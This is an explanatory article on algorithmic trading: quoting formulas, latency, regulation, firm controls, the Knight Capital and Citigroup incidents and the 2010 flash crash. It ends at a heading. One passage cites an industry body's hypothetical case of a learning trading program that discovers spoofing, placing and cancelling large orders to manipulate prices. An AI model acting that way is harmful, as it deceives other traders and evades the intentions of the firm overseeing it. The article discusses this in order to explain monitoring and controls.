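The bid is 99.98 and the ask is 100.02, so the spread, or the gap between them, is 0.04. A buyer who wants seven lots immediately pays 100.02 for five and 100.03 for two. A more patient buyer can add an order at 99.98 and hope that a seller comes down to that price. Many exchanges fill orders at the same price in the order they arrived, so this order has to wait behind the four lots already there, whereas one from a slightly faster program would have been nearer the front.

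A market maker is a firm that keeps both buy and sell orders in the book, so that others can trade without waiting. If it buys at 99.98 and sells at 100.02, it earns 0.04 per share. But if the price drops to 99.90 before it finds a buyer, it loses 0.08 per share, which is the profit from two such trades.

### A market maker's quote

A market maker that already holds a lot of a share wants to sell more than it wants to buy. In 2008 the mathematicians Marco Avellaneda and Sasha Stoikov published a formula that turns this preference into a price:

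r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

Here s is the middle price, halfway between the bid and the ask, and q is the number of lots the firm holds. If the firm has sold lots that it still has to buy back, q is negative. γ (gamma) stands for how strongly the firm dislikes risk, and σ² (sigma squared) is the variance of the price, which measures how much it moves in a given time. T is the time at which the firm stops trading and t is the time now, so T − t is the time left. The result, r, is the reservation price, roughly what another lot is worth to a firm in this position.

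Suppose the middle price is 100.00, the firm holds 10 lots, and γσ²(T − t) is 0.001. Then r = 100.00 − 10 × 0.001 = 99.99. The firm adds and subtracts a half-spread of 0.02, so it offers to buy at 99.97 and to sell at 100.01.

In the order book above, the firm's offer of 100.01 is now the lowest, while its bid of 99.97 is below other buyers' bids of 99.98. The firm will therefore tend to sell before it buys, and its holding will shrink. If it had sold 10 lots that it did not own, r would be 100.01 and its quotes would be 99.99 and 100.03, so it would be more likely to buy.

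If volatility, σ, doubles, σ² quadruples and r falls to 99.96. With the same half-spread, the firm would offer to sell at 99.98, and buyers already waiting at that price would buy its shares at once. The firm would probably also widen its half-spread, since each trade has become riskier.

A wider half-spread earns more per trade but attracts fewer trades. If a half-spread of 0.02 attracts 100 trades and one of 0.03 attracts 60, the narrower one earns more in total (2.00 against 1.80, if each trade is for one share).

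The formula also has a weakness late in the day. The adjustment approaches zero as T − t does, because of the assumption that the firm can value whatever it still holds at the middle price. A firm that has to sell everything before the close needs to lower its prices as time runs out, so a person has to change the formula or add a rule.

### From a price message to a trade

Suppose the firm's two orders, at 99.97 and 100.01, are in the order book when the price of a stock-index future rises by 0.05%. A future is a contract to trade at a later date, and this one's price follows the whole market.

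1. A message with the new price reaches the firm's computer, which updates its record of the market.
2. The program predicts the effect on the share. In the firm's past data, the share has moved 0.6 times as much as the future, so the program expects a rise of 0.03%, to 100.03.
3. The program recalculates its quotes. With 100.03 in place of s, r is 100.02, and the quotes become 100.00 and 100.04. The old offer at 100.01 is now too cheap, so the program sends a cancellation along with the new orders.
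4. The firm's pre-trade control checks the new orders against its limits on price and size.
5. The exchange's matching program receives the new buy order. The cheapest seller wants 100.02, so the order for one lot at 100.00 goes into the book, where it is now the bid. A seller then accepts it. The firm holds 11 lots, assuming that nobody took its old offer, and r falls by another 0.001.

The firm already holds 10 lots and values another at 100.02, so it has no reason to buy the five on offer at that price. A rival with the same forecast but no shares would value a lot at 100.03 and might buy all five. Two programs can therefore make the same forecast but act differently, depending on how many shares their firms already hold.

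Rivals will also want to buy at the old offer of 100.01, and their orders only have to reach the exchange before the cancellation does. In older London data, these races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

Firms rarely publish how long each step takes, but reaction times on Germany's derivatives exchange allow an estimate of the total. If cables and network equipment account for the entire 2,787-nanosecond minimum there, firms that react in under 2,830 nanoseconds read the message, decide, check the order and send it in less than 43 nanoseconds, about the time light takes to travel 13 metres.

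A program can't run an elaborate forecast in 43 nanoseconds, but it can run one in advance and store the result as a simple instruction, such as "if the futures price rises by 0.05%, cancel the offer". When a message with the new price arrives, the computer only has to compare two numbers. Programs that react more slowly can use more complex models, but they will usually lose the race for an obviously cheap offer.

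Distance also adds delay. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 metres in 1,000 nanoseconds, so a computer 10 kilometres from the exchange would lose about 100,000 nanoseconds on the round trip, ten times as long as a typical race. High-frequency firms therefore rent space beside the exchange's computers, an arrangement called co-location. In Tokyo, nearly all of their orders come from co-located computers, according to *Trends in High-Speed Trading* (2025), a report by Japan's financial regulator, the FSA.

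Many firms do not need the fastest equipment. Finance Magnates' *One in five quant firms lacks backup market data as volatility surges* describes a survey in which about 62% of firms that trade on mathematical models said they had to stay competitive on speed, but only 24% said they needed to be among the fastest. Almost three-quarters had suffered delays, lost data or complete outages when prices were moving sharply. Record times are therefore a poor guide to how a system performs in such conditions.

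### What people decide

People at the firm choose the strategy, such as making markets in a particular group of shares, and decide how much capital to risk on it. They set limits, such as a maximum holding of 50 lots. They decide when the program runs, and might switch it off a few minutes before a central bank announces interest rates. While it runs, they watch its results and can stop it.

Managers influence the prices a program offers through settings such as γ, rather than by choosing between 100.01 and 100.04 at a given moment. If a manager doubles γ, the reservation price of a firm holding 10 lots falls from 99.99 to 99.98, and the program applies the new setting to every later quote until someone changes it again. One such decision can affect thousands of orders that the manager never sees.

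High-speed firms in Tokyo use several strategies. The FSA attributes about 45% of the value they trade in shares to directional strategies, which bet on where a price is heading. It attributes about 15% to market making and about another 15% to arbitrage, which exploits price differences between related products. A market maker's orders help others to trade, while a directional program may compete with them for the same shares, so it is hard to praise or condemn high-speed trading as a whole.

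### When a trade counts as algorithmic

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, defines algorithmic trading much more broadly than high-frequency trading. Trading is algorithmic if a computer automatically determines individual parameters of an order with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to place the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards.

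The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, counts a trade as algorithmic if the computer chose the price, even when a trader had to authorise it (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). Otherwise, a firm could make a trader approve each order and then argue that its trading involves more than "limited or no human intervention" and so isn't algorithmic.

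| What the software does | What the trader does | Algorithmic? |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts the trader to a cheap share | Chooses price, size and timing, and sends the order | No |
| Chooses price and size | Approves the order | Yes |
| Only selects the exchange to which the order goes | Chooses everything else | No |
| Splits a large order and times the parts | Chooses the total | Yes |

The last row covers much ordinary investing. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 500,000 shares. A single order of that size would push the price down, so the fund's broker uses a program that spreads the sale over the day to match the usual pattern of trading. If 20% of a day's trading normally happens in the first hour, the program sells 100,000 shares in that hour, perhaps as 500 orders of 200. All 500 orders are algorithmic, even though a person decided to sell and the program may not need to trade quickly.

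ESMA's briefing is not binding, but its reading is the sensible one. A trader who approves hundreds of orders an hour has little time to question each price, and a wrong price does the same damage whether or not someone approved it. Under the opposite reading, a firm could escape the rules on testing and controls by adding an approval that changes nothing.

### How much trading programs do

This definition is so broad that it covers almost all professional trading. ESMA's briefing calls professional trading without algorithms "an exception nowadays", though it gives no percentage. In India, algorithms account for over half of share trading on the National Stock Exchange and around 40% on its rival BSE, according to Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump*.

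Japan has better official figures on high-frequency firms than most places because its law has required them to register since 2018. There were 55 registered firms in June 2025. The regulator can therefore count their actual orders, and it published these shares for the first half of 2025.

| High-speed traders' share of | Tokyo shares | Osaka futures and options |
|---|---|---|
| New orders | about 75% | about 99% |
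| Cancelled orders | about 85% | about 99% |
| Executed orders | 30–40% | about 65% |
| Value traded | 32–37% | about 35–50% |

High-speed firms do nearly all of the business in Osaka or less than half of it, depending on the row of the table. The market maker in the example above shows why. Its program cancels its orders and sends new ones each time the future's price moves, and most of those orders never result in a trade. Other traders' programs do this too, though less often. Across the Australian share market, the ratio of orders to trades was 8.9 in early 2026, according to ASIC's *Equity market data for quarter ending March 2026* (2026). High-frequency traders can therefore send most of the orders in a market while doing only a third of the trading.

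Estimates of high-frequency trading's share of the market also differ because researchers disagree about who counts as a high-frequency trader. ESMA used two methods in a study of 100 European shares in May 2013, which WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* describes. The first counted only firms whose main business is high-frequency trading and put their share at 24% of the value traded. The second classified traders by behaviour, such as how quickly they cancel orders, and so included the fast trading desks of investment banks. It gave 43%, the upper figure in CMS's *ESMA* (2014), a law firm's summary.

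A count of specialist firms misses any fast trading by banks, which can matter a great deal. Banks handled nearly 63% of the value traded in French shares in 2024, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AMF Study Highlights Stable Yet Shifting Landscape of French Equity Market Participants* (2026), though much of that is slow trading for clients.

Indian exchange data instead group orders by the location of the computer that sends them. TradingQnA's *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026) reports that orders from co-located computers, which sit in rented space beside the exchange, made up a record 43.4% of share turnover on the National Stock Exchange in the financial year that began in April 2026. This measure includes fast banks, but also anyone else who rents that space, however slowly they trade.

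Estimates of high-frequency firms' share of trading also differ because researchers divide by different totals. These firms are most active in continuous order books like the one above. According to ESMA's *Call for evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026), open continuous books' share of EU equity trading fell from about 54% in 2022 to 45% in 2025, as more trading moved to closing auctions and to firms that trade directly with their clients. If high-frequency firms did 40% of the trading in these books and none elsewhere, their share of all trading would be 18%.

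The choice is just as important in the United States. MEMX's *Retail Trading Insights* reports that exchanges handled only 48% of share volume in June 2025, while 34% went through wholesalers, which fill small investors' orders themselves. Trade publications often put the high-frequency share of American trading at around half, but that number means little unless they state whether it includes the wholesalers.

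Every trade has two sides. Suppose high-frequency firms account for 70 of the 200 sides in 100 trades. Japan's regulator would count their share as 35%. But if they never trade with each other, they take part in 70 of the 100 trades, and a newspaper could correctly report that they are involved in 70% of trading.

These differences make comparisons between countries unreliable. Global Trading (2025), a trade magazine, compares the official figure of 35% for Tokyo shares with its own estimate of 17% for Eurex, the German derivatives exchange. Some of the world's fastest trading takes place on Eurex, so the gap probably comes partly from how the figures were calculated.

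### Statistics, machine learning and language models

Trading firms have used statistical models for decades. The rule that a share moves 0.6 times as much as a future is a simple regression, which anyone with the same data can check. *AI in Trading* (2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, places such rules at one end of a scale that runs through machine learning to generative AI, which includes language models.

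A more advanced model doesn't necessarily make more of the decision. A neural network might use hundreds of inputs to forecast the share price, but if the firm puts that forecast into the same formula in place of s, people have still chosen how the program turns it into a quote. FMSB found that the most common use of AI in trading is to forecast price or volume, with conventional software deciding what to do with the forecast.

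Reinforcement learning can also replace the formula with a rule that the program learns from the profit its quotes earn. FMSB gives a hypothetical example in which two firms use such programs to make markets in corporate bonds. One program might learn that its sell orders fill faster if it briefly places large buy orders and then cancels them. This is spoofing, a form of market manipulation, though nobody would have asked the program to do it. A firm can read the Avellaneda–Stoikov formula and see that it doesn't spoof, but with a learned rule the firm has to look for spoofing in the program's orders. FMSB therefore wants firms to focus on monitoring what complex models do rather than trying to explain how they work internally.

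Language models are too slow for the fastest trading, but they can process text. In another FMSB example, a currency dealer uses one to turn news, analysts' reports and central-bank statements into a signal of market mood. Other models combine that signal with prices and the dealer's own holdings, and a pricing program then sets the quote. Automatic limits apply before any trade. Because the language model is several steps removed from the market, a misread headline would change one input among many.

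An agent built on a language model could read the same headline, decide to sell a currency, choose the amount and send the order without anyone having written a rule for that situation. People would still choose its goal and limits, but they would no longer choose its strategy in detail.

### What firms let AI do

ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, and several national authorities collected replies from 728 financial firms in the third quarter of 2025 for the survey *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (February 2026). The firms described 836 uses of AI, including those still under development. Most were for office work such as drafting, summarising and writing code. Only 10 were for algorithmic trading and 3 for high-frequency trading, together 1.6% of the total.

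About 17% of the uses involved agents, mostly for internal work. Firms described 10% of these agents as highly autonomous, with the "human out of the loop". That is roughly 14 agents across all types of task, and the published results don't show whether any of them traded.

These results seem to conflict with ESMA's briefing on algorithmic trading, published the same month, which states that AI "has transformed" the field. The survey probably missed much of the AI used in trading. It asked each firm for no more than three main uses, according to Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal*, so a bank with dozens could have left out its trading desk. Portugal and Malta supplied 44% of the replies, while only eight came from the Netherlands, where several of Europe's largest high-frequency firms are based. Firms that have used regression or decision trees for 20 years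 may not think of them as AI. The 1.6% figure is also a share of reported uses, not of orders, and a single program can send millions of orders.

FMSB looked at trading more closely and, in February 2026, reported no fully autonomous AI and no generative AI in direct trading. It defines a "fully autonomous" system as one that no human supervises. The high-frequency program described above sends every order without approval, but it would not meet that definition because people watch it and can stop it. The finding therefore does not rule out a great deal of automatic trading.

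Breeden's account for the Bank of England, in which firms mostly kept autonomous AI to tasks such as research, cites FMSB's review as its evidence, so the two amount to one source. The review draws on conversations with FMSB's own members, who know their systems better than any outsider but also have reasons to make them sound low-risk. GlobalCapital's *AI adoption soars as capital markets push to automate* quotes Johannes Kramer, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, who told an industry conference that firms seemed to play down their use of AI in trading, perhaps because of regulators or their reputation.

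Agents built on language models probably still placed few orders at large trading firms in early 2026, because they are slow and their mistakes could be expensive. The evidence is weaker for slower strategies, where an agent could take a minute to decide without losing anything. The evidence is also ageing quickly, because the survey predates several generations of models. Japan's register suggests a better method than asking firms to describe themselves. Regulators could require firms to label orders initiated by AI agents and then count them directly, as Japan already does for high-speed trading.

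## Controls inside the trading firm

A trading program can send thousands of orders before anyone at the firm notices a mistake, so the firm must build most of its safeguards before the program starts. American brokers that send orders to an exchange must follow the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5). In the EU, firms that trade by algorithm must follow RTS 6, a standard under MiFID II, and Britain applies its own version.

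### From the first test to the last check

| Control | What it does | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tries the program in simulated markets | Programs run the tests, people judge the results |
| Approval for release | Allows a new or changed program to trade | A person |
| Price and size limits | Block individual orders | A program |
| Position limits | Block orders that would take the firm's exposure too high | A program, if the firm has connected the limit to its orders |
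| Live monitoring | Looks for unusual trading as it happens | Programs raise alerts, people respond |
| Kill switch | Cancels open orders and stops new ones | Usually a person, sometimes a program |
| Surveillance | Searches past trading for manipulation | Programs flag cases, people investigate |

Suppose the market maker in the earlier example wants to change how its program sets prices. It checks that the new version communicates correctly with the exchange's system, then runs it in a simulated market, perhaps with prices from a past crisis. RTS 6 also requires a stress test. According to ESMA, the firm's systems must handle twice their highest volume of the previous six months, so a firm that peaked at 40 million messages a day has to test with 80 million.

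Under a rule summarised in the *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a firm may release or substantially update a trading program only if a person designated by senior management has authorised it and trading limits are already in place. Many firms start with small pilot trades and watch them closely.

Once the program is trading, each order has to pass automatic limits on price, value and number of shares. If a share trades at 100.00 and the price limit is 2%, the price check rejects any buy order above 102.00. Other limits cap the number of messages and how often a strategy may repeat.

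These limits can be hard or soft blocks. A hard block stops the order, and the trader can't override it. A soft block warns the trader at a lower threshold, but the trader can still go ahead. RTS 6 requires hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends adding soft ones. ESMA also expects trading, risk and compliance staff to set the hard limits together, and it wants firms to prevent traders from getting round a limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones.

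A position limit has to take account of unfilled orders. If a market maker may hold at most 50 lots, already holds 45 and has orders out to buy another 10, it is within the limit when only its holdings are counted. But if sellers fill all its orders, it will hold 55 lots.

While the program runs, staff watch for signs of disorderly trading. If they find a serious fault, they can use the kill switch, which under RTS 6 must be able to cancel all of the firm's open orders immediately but can't reverse completed trades. A market maker that stops its program while holding 40 lots still has to sell them, and it earns nothing in the meantime. Staff who are unsure what is wrong therefore have a reason to look for the fault before stopping the program, but the delay can be very expensive.

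### Who has to sign

Under the American rule, the chief executive answers for the controls. The rule has three main parts, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share markets. Subsection (b) requires a documented system of controls. Subsection (c) requires the broker to block orders that would exceed its capital limits or a customer's credit limits, orders with a wrong price or size, and apparent duplicates. Subsection (e) requires a review at least once a year, after which the chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

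RTS 6 requires a yearly check as well. The firm's risk managers assess its compliance article by article, internal auditors (if the firm has them) review the result, and senior management approves it. The main difference is that RTS 6 also requires a named person to authorize each software release. This is useful because a yearly review can't establish whether software released months later was installed correctly.

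ESMA holds a trading firm fully responsible for algorithms it gets from a vendor and expects the firm to be able to suspend them without the vendor's consent. A broker that lets clients send orders through its systems must apply its own limits to those orders, even if the clients have their own checks.

### Knight Capital: old code on the eighth server

Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed American shares in 2011 and 2012. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might send ten orders for 100 each. The SEC found that the router sent millions of orders that no customer wanted.

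1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. The function included a counter that stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program. Without it, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely, but nobody retested the old code.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused a flag, or yes-or-no marker, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not have a second person check the work.
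4. On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
5. The market opened at 9:30. Orders carrying the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which sent child orders again and again for parent orders that were already complete.
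6. Staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 shares. Knight was left with unwanted purchases worth about $3.5 billion and unwanted sales worth about $3.15 billion, and lost over $460 million on them. Other traders were affected too, as the price moved by more than 10% in 37 of the shares, with Knight accounting for over half of the trading in each.

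The trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so a cap on the size of single orders would probably have let them through. Knight had a price limit, but it did not apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened. A check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have caught the fault, since the child orders soon totaled far more than the customers had asked for. ESMA now expects firms to make this cumulative check.

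A working position limit would also have stopped the orders. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders. The firm's exposure grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit could have acted almost immediately. Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen that didn't display the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Knight had no procedure for halting the router, and its technicians had no guidance on when to disconnect it.

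In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the firm's yearly certificate, which said that it had "processes" to comply with the rule when it should have said that its controls did comply. The SEC treated this as a violation but accepted that the wording was an unintentional drafting error. Better wording would have made little difference, because the reviews behind the certificate had never covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data for live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without considering whether other systems could send wrong orders.

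Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. It paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss gave other firms a much stronger reason to improve their controls.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings in one box

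On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

The trader checked the total, but in a field that depended on an outside data feed, which was down. The software used a price of −1 instead, multiplied it by 58 million and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct value.

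At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings at once, and overrode them without reading the whole list. One soft warning should have given the basket's total value, but because of the missing data it showed only that the software could not find the figure. A final box showed a total of about $196 billion for the remaining orders, and the trader clicked "OK".

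| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader created the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248bn |
| Trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspended them during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| Nothing stopped them until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

An algorithm had begun selling the remaining $189 billion in small portions to spread the sale over the day. Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside Britain was down just over 4% from its previous close. At 09:07 the trader noticed that the desk's position was badly wrong, and at 09:10, after several attempts, cancelled the orders. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

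The algorithm's slow pace limited the damage. Citigroup sold less than 1% of the $189 billion in those 14 minutes, so the trader had time to prevent most of the sale. If the program had tried to sell everything at once, stopping the sale would have depended almost entirely on the automatic controls.

The FCA found that the main failure was the lack of a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by the time of the incident, but the bank had never introduced it in London. The existing hard block applied to each share separately and was set at $2 billion. A basket of 349 shares could therefore be worth hundreds of billions of dollars without any single order reaching the limit.

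Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved by more than a set percentage after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it again until after the incident. The control stopped only eight of the orders, and would have stopped more with the threshold at 5%.

Live monitoring also failed. Because of staff leave, the team that normally watched such trades had handed its duties to another desk eight minutes before the order. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not pass them on. It was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market, and it telephoned other desks and searched the news to find the cause. A separate monitoring team's system had filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team sent an email at 09:31, about 20 minutes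 after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later after getting no reply.

Britain's two financial regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, according to Foot Anstey's *Enforcement Watch*. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined it £33.9 million. The PRA's fine also covered events before the incident. Citigroup received a 30% discount on both fines for settling. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, reports that the case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

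Citigroup added a $4 billion limit on baskets in London within two weeks. The limit would have stopped this order, but not a mistaken order for $3.9 billion, which would have been 67 times what the trader intended. A hard limit has to allow the largest genuine orders, so catching smaller mistakes depends on warnings that people read.

ESMA recommends making traders take an active step to override a warning, such as re-entering the order's details. In Citigroup's case, the trader might have typed 58 million into the wrong field a second time. It would be safer to make the trader type the order's total value before it goes ahead. Anyone who intends to sell $58 million is likely to notice the mistake if they have to type a 12-digit figure.

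### What the FCA found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many applied them on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm.

The weaknesses were mostly in testing, documentation and staffing. Some firms had outdated policies or unclear procedures for releasing programs, and some had not defined which changes were large enough to require a new test. In some firms, compliance staff did not understand the controls well enough to challenge the traders. Some simulations covered too few kinds of market, and firms that bought algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations.

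Administrative faults like these can have serious consequences. Knight also had no written procedure for installing code on its router, and that omission let one technician's oversight reach the market. The FCA's finding that all ten firms had adequate limits is encouraging, but it relied on the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, data it requested from them and meetings with staff. It did not report testing the controls itself by sending faulty orders through them.

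Large banks seem to have had more serious problems. The FCA's *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026), updated on 2 November, lists algorithmic trading controls among its key areas for making banks more resilient. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* that the regulator had found failures that led to unintended trading positions and undetected gaps in monitoring. A bank has an unintended position when it has bought or sold shares or contracts it never meant to, as Knight did. The warning also covered data management and the general resilience of banks' systems, so trading programs may not have caused all of these failures. But undetected gaps in monitoring are particularly worrying, because staff who see no alerts can't tell whether trading is normal or the alerts are missing.

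### When small changes add up

Knight's staff changed its software on particular days and could have tested it properly after each change. Some newer programs adjust themselves continually. RTS 6 requires a firm to retest an algorithm after a "material change", and ESMA warned in February 2026 that a series of small recalibrations could add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

For example, the market maker's program forecasts that the share will move 0.6 times as much as the stock-index future. Suppose the program recalculates this number every night, and the firm requires a new test if the number changes by more than 5% in one night. If the number rises by 1% each night, it will be 22% higher after 20 nights, at about 0.73, without triggering a test.

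In a calm market the difference hardly matters. But if the future suddenly falls by 2%, the tested program would predict a fall in the share from 100.00 to 98.80, and the current one a fall to 98.54. The gap of 0.26 is 13 times the half-spread of 0.02 that the firm normally earns. The new number may well be right, because the share may have become more sensitive to the market, but nobody has checked how the whole program behaves with it.

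The firm can fix the problem in this example by comparing each night's number with the last tested one instead of the previous night's. The total change would then pass 5% on the fifth night and trigger a test. A neural network is harder to check this way because it may have millions of internal numbers, and changing a few of them slightly can have more effect than changing many of them a lot. The firm would do better to run the tested and current versions on the same recorded market data, including some crashes, and compare the orders they produce. This can reveal drift only in conditions like those in the recordings.

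ESMA suggests that firms consider testing again whenever they retrain or modify a machine-learning component. This works for a model retrained once a month. A program that learns from every trade would need a new test after each trade, so in practice the firm has to decide how much learning to allow between tests.

Perhaps few firms face the most extreme version of this problem yet. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published in October 2026, found that firms still made limited use of AI for autonomous trading, as Jakubowski reported in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). But models that aren't autonomous can also drift, including ordinary statistical calculations like the nightly forecast above.

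### Is it enough to monitor the outputs?

FMSB would rather have firms monitor what complex models do than try to explain them. It also wants independent controls between the models and the market. For example, if a model generates an order for too many shares, a limit on order size blocks it, whatever the reason for the order.

Knight's failure supports this argument. A simple check on the router's output would have stopped the orders even if nobody at the firm remembered what Power Peg was. Finding an explanation can also be slow, and Knight's losses grew while its staff looked for one. Independent checks on a faulty program's orders are probably a better way to limit its losses than any attempt to understand the program.

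Pre-trade controls work less well when each order is harmless on its own but the combination is not. Suppose the spoofing program described earlier has one lot to sell, so it briefly adds an order to buy 20 lots at a normal price. The order is within the size and price limits, and the firm would stay below its maximum holding even if a seller accepted it, so the order passes every control.

Surveillance software can look for the pattern afterwards, such as large buy orders that disappear as soon as a sale goes through. But an honest market maker also cancels its buy order after a sale, because its formula then gives a slightly higher price. The software has to distinguish the two by details such as the size of the orders and how often the pattern recurs, and a person has to judge the doubtful cases. The FCA found that at some firms a few employees had to handle many surveillance alerts, and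 that some firms considered the risk of market abuse more thoroughly in surveillance than in testing. A firm that waits for surveillance may discover the manipulation only after other traders have lost money.

A forecasting model's past accuracy can also give a firm false reassurance. FMSB points out that a firm can measure a forecast's accuracy afterwards without knowing how the model produced it. But a model can be accurate on 250 ordinary days and fail on the first day of a crisis, when the firm most needs it to work, and measuring the error that evening doesn't recover the day's losses. Simulated crises can reveal some of these failures beforehand, provided the firm tests the version it uses for trading.

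Monitoring also has to lead to action. Citigroup's systems detected that the orders were unusually large, but the people who received the alerts did not connect them with the falling market. The bank's price threshold had also been too loose for two years. A firm that relies on limits to contain a changing model therefore has to keep reviewing them, and the most serious alerts should stop trading automatically.

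ESMA asks firms to monitor outputs, but it also says that trading algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. A firm may be able to meet a modest version of this requirement by explaining what a model is designed to achieve, which data it uses and what it may not do. Explaining why a neural network set a price of 100.01 instead of 100.02 would be harder, and ESMA's briefing does not specify how detailed the explanation must be. The EU's AI Act adds little pressure on firms to explain their models, since it does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk.

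FMSB concedes that highly independent trading agents would make it difficult to decide how to test a system and whether its controls are adequate. A cautious firm could let the program learn in a simulator or on a copy of live data while a fixed, tested version does the trading. The firm would replace the trading version only after the new one had passed the same tests and a named person had approved it. The program would adapt more slowly, which could cost the firm money when markets change quickly, but the approval would apply to the program actually sending the orders.

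## When many trading programs react together

A trading firm's controls check only its own orders, not what rival firms' programs are about to do, so a market can fall sharply while every program in it stays within its limits.

Suppose a share trades at 100 and five firms hold 100 lots each. To limit its losses, each firm has set its program to sell everything if the price drops to a certain level, which is 99 for the first firm and 98, 97, 96 and 95 for the others. Each sale of 100 lots pushes the price down by 1. If bad news takes the price to 99, the first program sells, the price drops to 98, and the second program sells too. After the fifth sale the price is 94. Every program has done what its firm approved, but a fall of 1% has become a fall of 6%. If the second firm had chosen 97 instead of 98, the selling would have stopped after the first sale.

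Firms can also deepen a fall in prices when they stop buying. A market maker has to stop when it reaches its position limit, and if most market makers reach their limits at the same time, sellers find few buyers left.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In roughly 36 minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by about 9% and then recovered much of the loss. The SEC and the CFTC, which regulates American futures markets, published a joint account that September.

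At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, an investor that owned shares started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a fall in the shares' price. The contracts were worth $4.1 billion, according to Professional Adviser's *'Flash crash' started by single trade of index futures*. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the investor could have had a person manage the sale but chose a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "regardless of price or time".

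High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts at first. They don't like to hold much for long, so they soon began to sell, often to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, which the investor's program used to set its selling pace. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume would sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 changed hands. If fast traders passing contracts back and forth raised that volume to 40,000, it would sell 3,600, even though no more investors wanted to buy.

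According to official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, investors who were trying to change their holdings, not just trade in and out, sold about 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 and bought about 50,000. Short-term traders had to absorb the other 30,000. Meanwhile, according to regulators cited in *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021), most participants' systems stopped automatically when the sudden fall reached hard risk limits, while some high-frequency firms carried on because their programs calculated that trading was still profitable. Stopping was a sensible precaution for each firm, but together the firms that stopped left the market with very few buyers.

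At 2:45:28 an automatic control at the futures exchange, CME, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to rise.

Many individual shares were still falling. Some market makers had withdrawn, and others had left only "stub quotes", offers to buy at prices so low that they never expected anyone to accept. Programs selling at any available price accepted them, so some shares sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those just before the crash.

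### Disputes over the cause

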